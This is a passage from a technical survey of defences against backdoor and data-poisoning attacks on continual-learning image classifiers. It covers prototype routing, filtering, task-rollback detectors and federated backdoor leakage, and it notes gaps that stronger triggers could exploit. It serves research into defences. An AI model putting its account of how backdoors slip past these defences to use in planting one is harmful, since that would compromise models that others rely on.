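Choosing the most confident module is even riskier at test time. Suppose the module for apples contains a backdoor and the module for foxes is clean. Given an image of a fox with the trigger, the apple module might assign "apple" a probability of 99%, while the fox module assigns "fox" 90%. A system that uses the more confident module outputs "apple", so one poisoned module can affect inputs from every task.

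Prototype routing picks the module before any module has processed the image, so the poisoned module's confidence has no effect on the choice. Suppose the prototypes are $(1, 0)$ for apple and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for fox, and the trigger moves a fox image's features to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The image is 0.28 from the fox prototype and 0.63 from the apple prototype, so it still goes to the fox module, which is clean.

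Lin and colleagues measured the benefit by adding the parts of the defence one at a time, again on CIFAR-100 with BadNets:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 55.68% | 3.22% |
| With initial training on the kept images | 61.78% | 1.19% |
| With relabelling as well | 90.67% | 1.47% |
| With prototype routing as well | 90.21% | 0.07% |

Prototype routing cut attack success from 1.47% to 0.07%, but the filter had already removed most of the backdoor. Testing prototype routing on poisoned modules without the filter would show how much it lowers attack success by itself. Routing couldn't protect triggered images from the poisoned module's own task, because the correct module for those images is the backdoored one.

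The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on relabelling. Here it raised accuracy by almost 29 points, but in the three-run comparison the method was slightly more accurate without it. The three-run version may have used prototype routing throughout. If so, relabelling may matter only when the system routes by confidence.

Routing by distance also assumes that the trigger doesn't move the backbone's features very far. If a stronger trigger moved the fox image's features to $(0.96, 0.28)$, the distances would be reversed, and the image would go to the apple module. Optimised triggers like those in *Attack On Prompt* and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* might move features that far, but Lin and colleagues tested neither. An attacker who tampered with the backbone could choose the destination module in advance.

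### Other defences for continual learners

Few researchers have tested defences against backdoors over a sequence of tasks. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026), which plants backdoors in anomaly detectors for connected devices, leaves defences to future work. Most existing tests involve networks whose main weights keep changing.

Zhong and colleagues attacked 11 such learners, mainly on ten tasks made by shuffling the pixels of handwritten digits. When they poisoned the first task of a learner with generative replay, its accuracy on triggered images from all later tasks fell to nearly zero. When they poisoned only the last task, accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks fell by about 30%. In a related test, the replay generator copied the trigger and added it even to artificial images of digits from a task the attacker had not poisoned.

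They found that activation clustering could detect their trigger, a visible checkerboard that is easier to detect than a faint pattern. This method also divides each class into two clusters, but it uses the features of a network trained on the poisoned data. It can therefore use that network's strong response to the trigger, which a frozen backbone never develops.

*Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer, 2023) proposes a defense that exploits the attacker's need to keep the trigger faint. The defender trains the model with a more visible pattern meant to overpower the attacker's, and doesn't need to know the target class or what the trigger looks like. Umer tested this on learners that replay real or generated examples, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reports a considerable improvement in robustness. The attacks aim to make the model forget a chosen task or class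 when the trigger is present, so the results may not apply to a trigger that works on every class.

#### Undoing a whole task

Another approach is to save the model before each task and restore the saved copy if the task looks poisoned. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested a detector for this purpose in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. It measures how much training on a task changes the average activity in each layer, and flags the task if the change builds up faster across the layers than it did for an early task known to be clean.

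The attacks corrupted the training images, for example by blurring them, but did not plant a backdoor. When the attacker corrupted every class, the detector judged 92.3% of tasks correctly and caught 80% of the attacks. These figures fell to 86.2% and 60% when the attacker corrupted half the classes.

Because 92% of the tasks were clean, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate, which makes these accuracies less impressive. Out of 100 tasks, the figures imply about six correct and six false alarms for the first attack, and about five correct and eleven false alarms for the second. Each false alarm would make the system skip a clean task and fail to learn its classes. Pawlak and colleagues note that a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

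Restoring an earlier state is easy in a system with one frozen module per task, since the operator only has to delete the poisoned module and its prototypes. Detecting the attack would be harder. The backbone's activity on a given image doesn't change between tasks, so only the small module could show signs of the attack, and a backdoor in 5% of the images would probably alter that module less than blurring all of them would. Checking accuracy on held-out images wouldn't help much either because, as Pawlak and colleagues point out, validation images taken from a supplier's data would include some of the poisoned ones.

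*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies another difficulty with judging a task by how much it changes the model. A large change may mean that the new task is poisoned, or that a clean task is correcting damage from an earlier poisoned one. Their method compares the two most recent changes in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them.

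Suppose a model has a single weight, and regularisation lets each task move it only halfway to the value that suits that task best. If $\Delta_t$ is the change during task $t$, their score in this simple case is

$$d_t = |2\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1}|$$

The weight starts at 0, which suits all the clean tasks, and had not changed during the previous task:

| Task | Best value for the task | Weight after training | Change | Score |
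|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, poisoned | 16 | 8 | +8 | 16 |
| 2, clean | 0 | 4 | −4 | 16 |
| 3, clean | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4, clean | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The weight keeps changing for several tasks after the attack, but the score is high only while the poisoned task is one of the two most recent. The operator can then reject a flagged task by blocking its update.

Hu and Duan prove that this kind of defence lets the model converge to the best solution if the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, however strongly. They also prove that no regularisation-based method can guarantee convergence in general if the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and shifts their data in a consistent direction. The attacker's changes can then look the same as real differences between tasks. Both results concern the model's overall error, which a backdoor hardly affects, so a backdoor could remain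 in a model that converges on ordinary inputs.

#### Small errors that accumulate

A filter that works well on one task may still fail over many. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) studied a model that many participants train together over a long period. The filter lets through a little poison in each round, and the errors add up until the backdoor works, which they call backdoor leakage. Their defence trains a second "shadow" model alongside the main one, with a filter and a limit on how long it trains, so that it has less time to absorb the poison that gets through. The published version (2023) reports that this defence performs significantly better than existing ones.

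Separate modules should limit this kind of accumulation. If each task contains 250 poisoned images and a filter catches 98% of them, five get through per task. After ten tasks, a module shared by all of them will have trained on 50 poisoned images, while a module trained on only one task will have seen five. Replay would weaken this advantage. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) warns that a small replay buffer can make the problem worse, since each poisoned example makes up a larger share of the replayed data.
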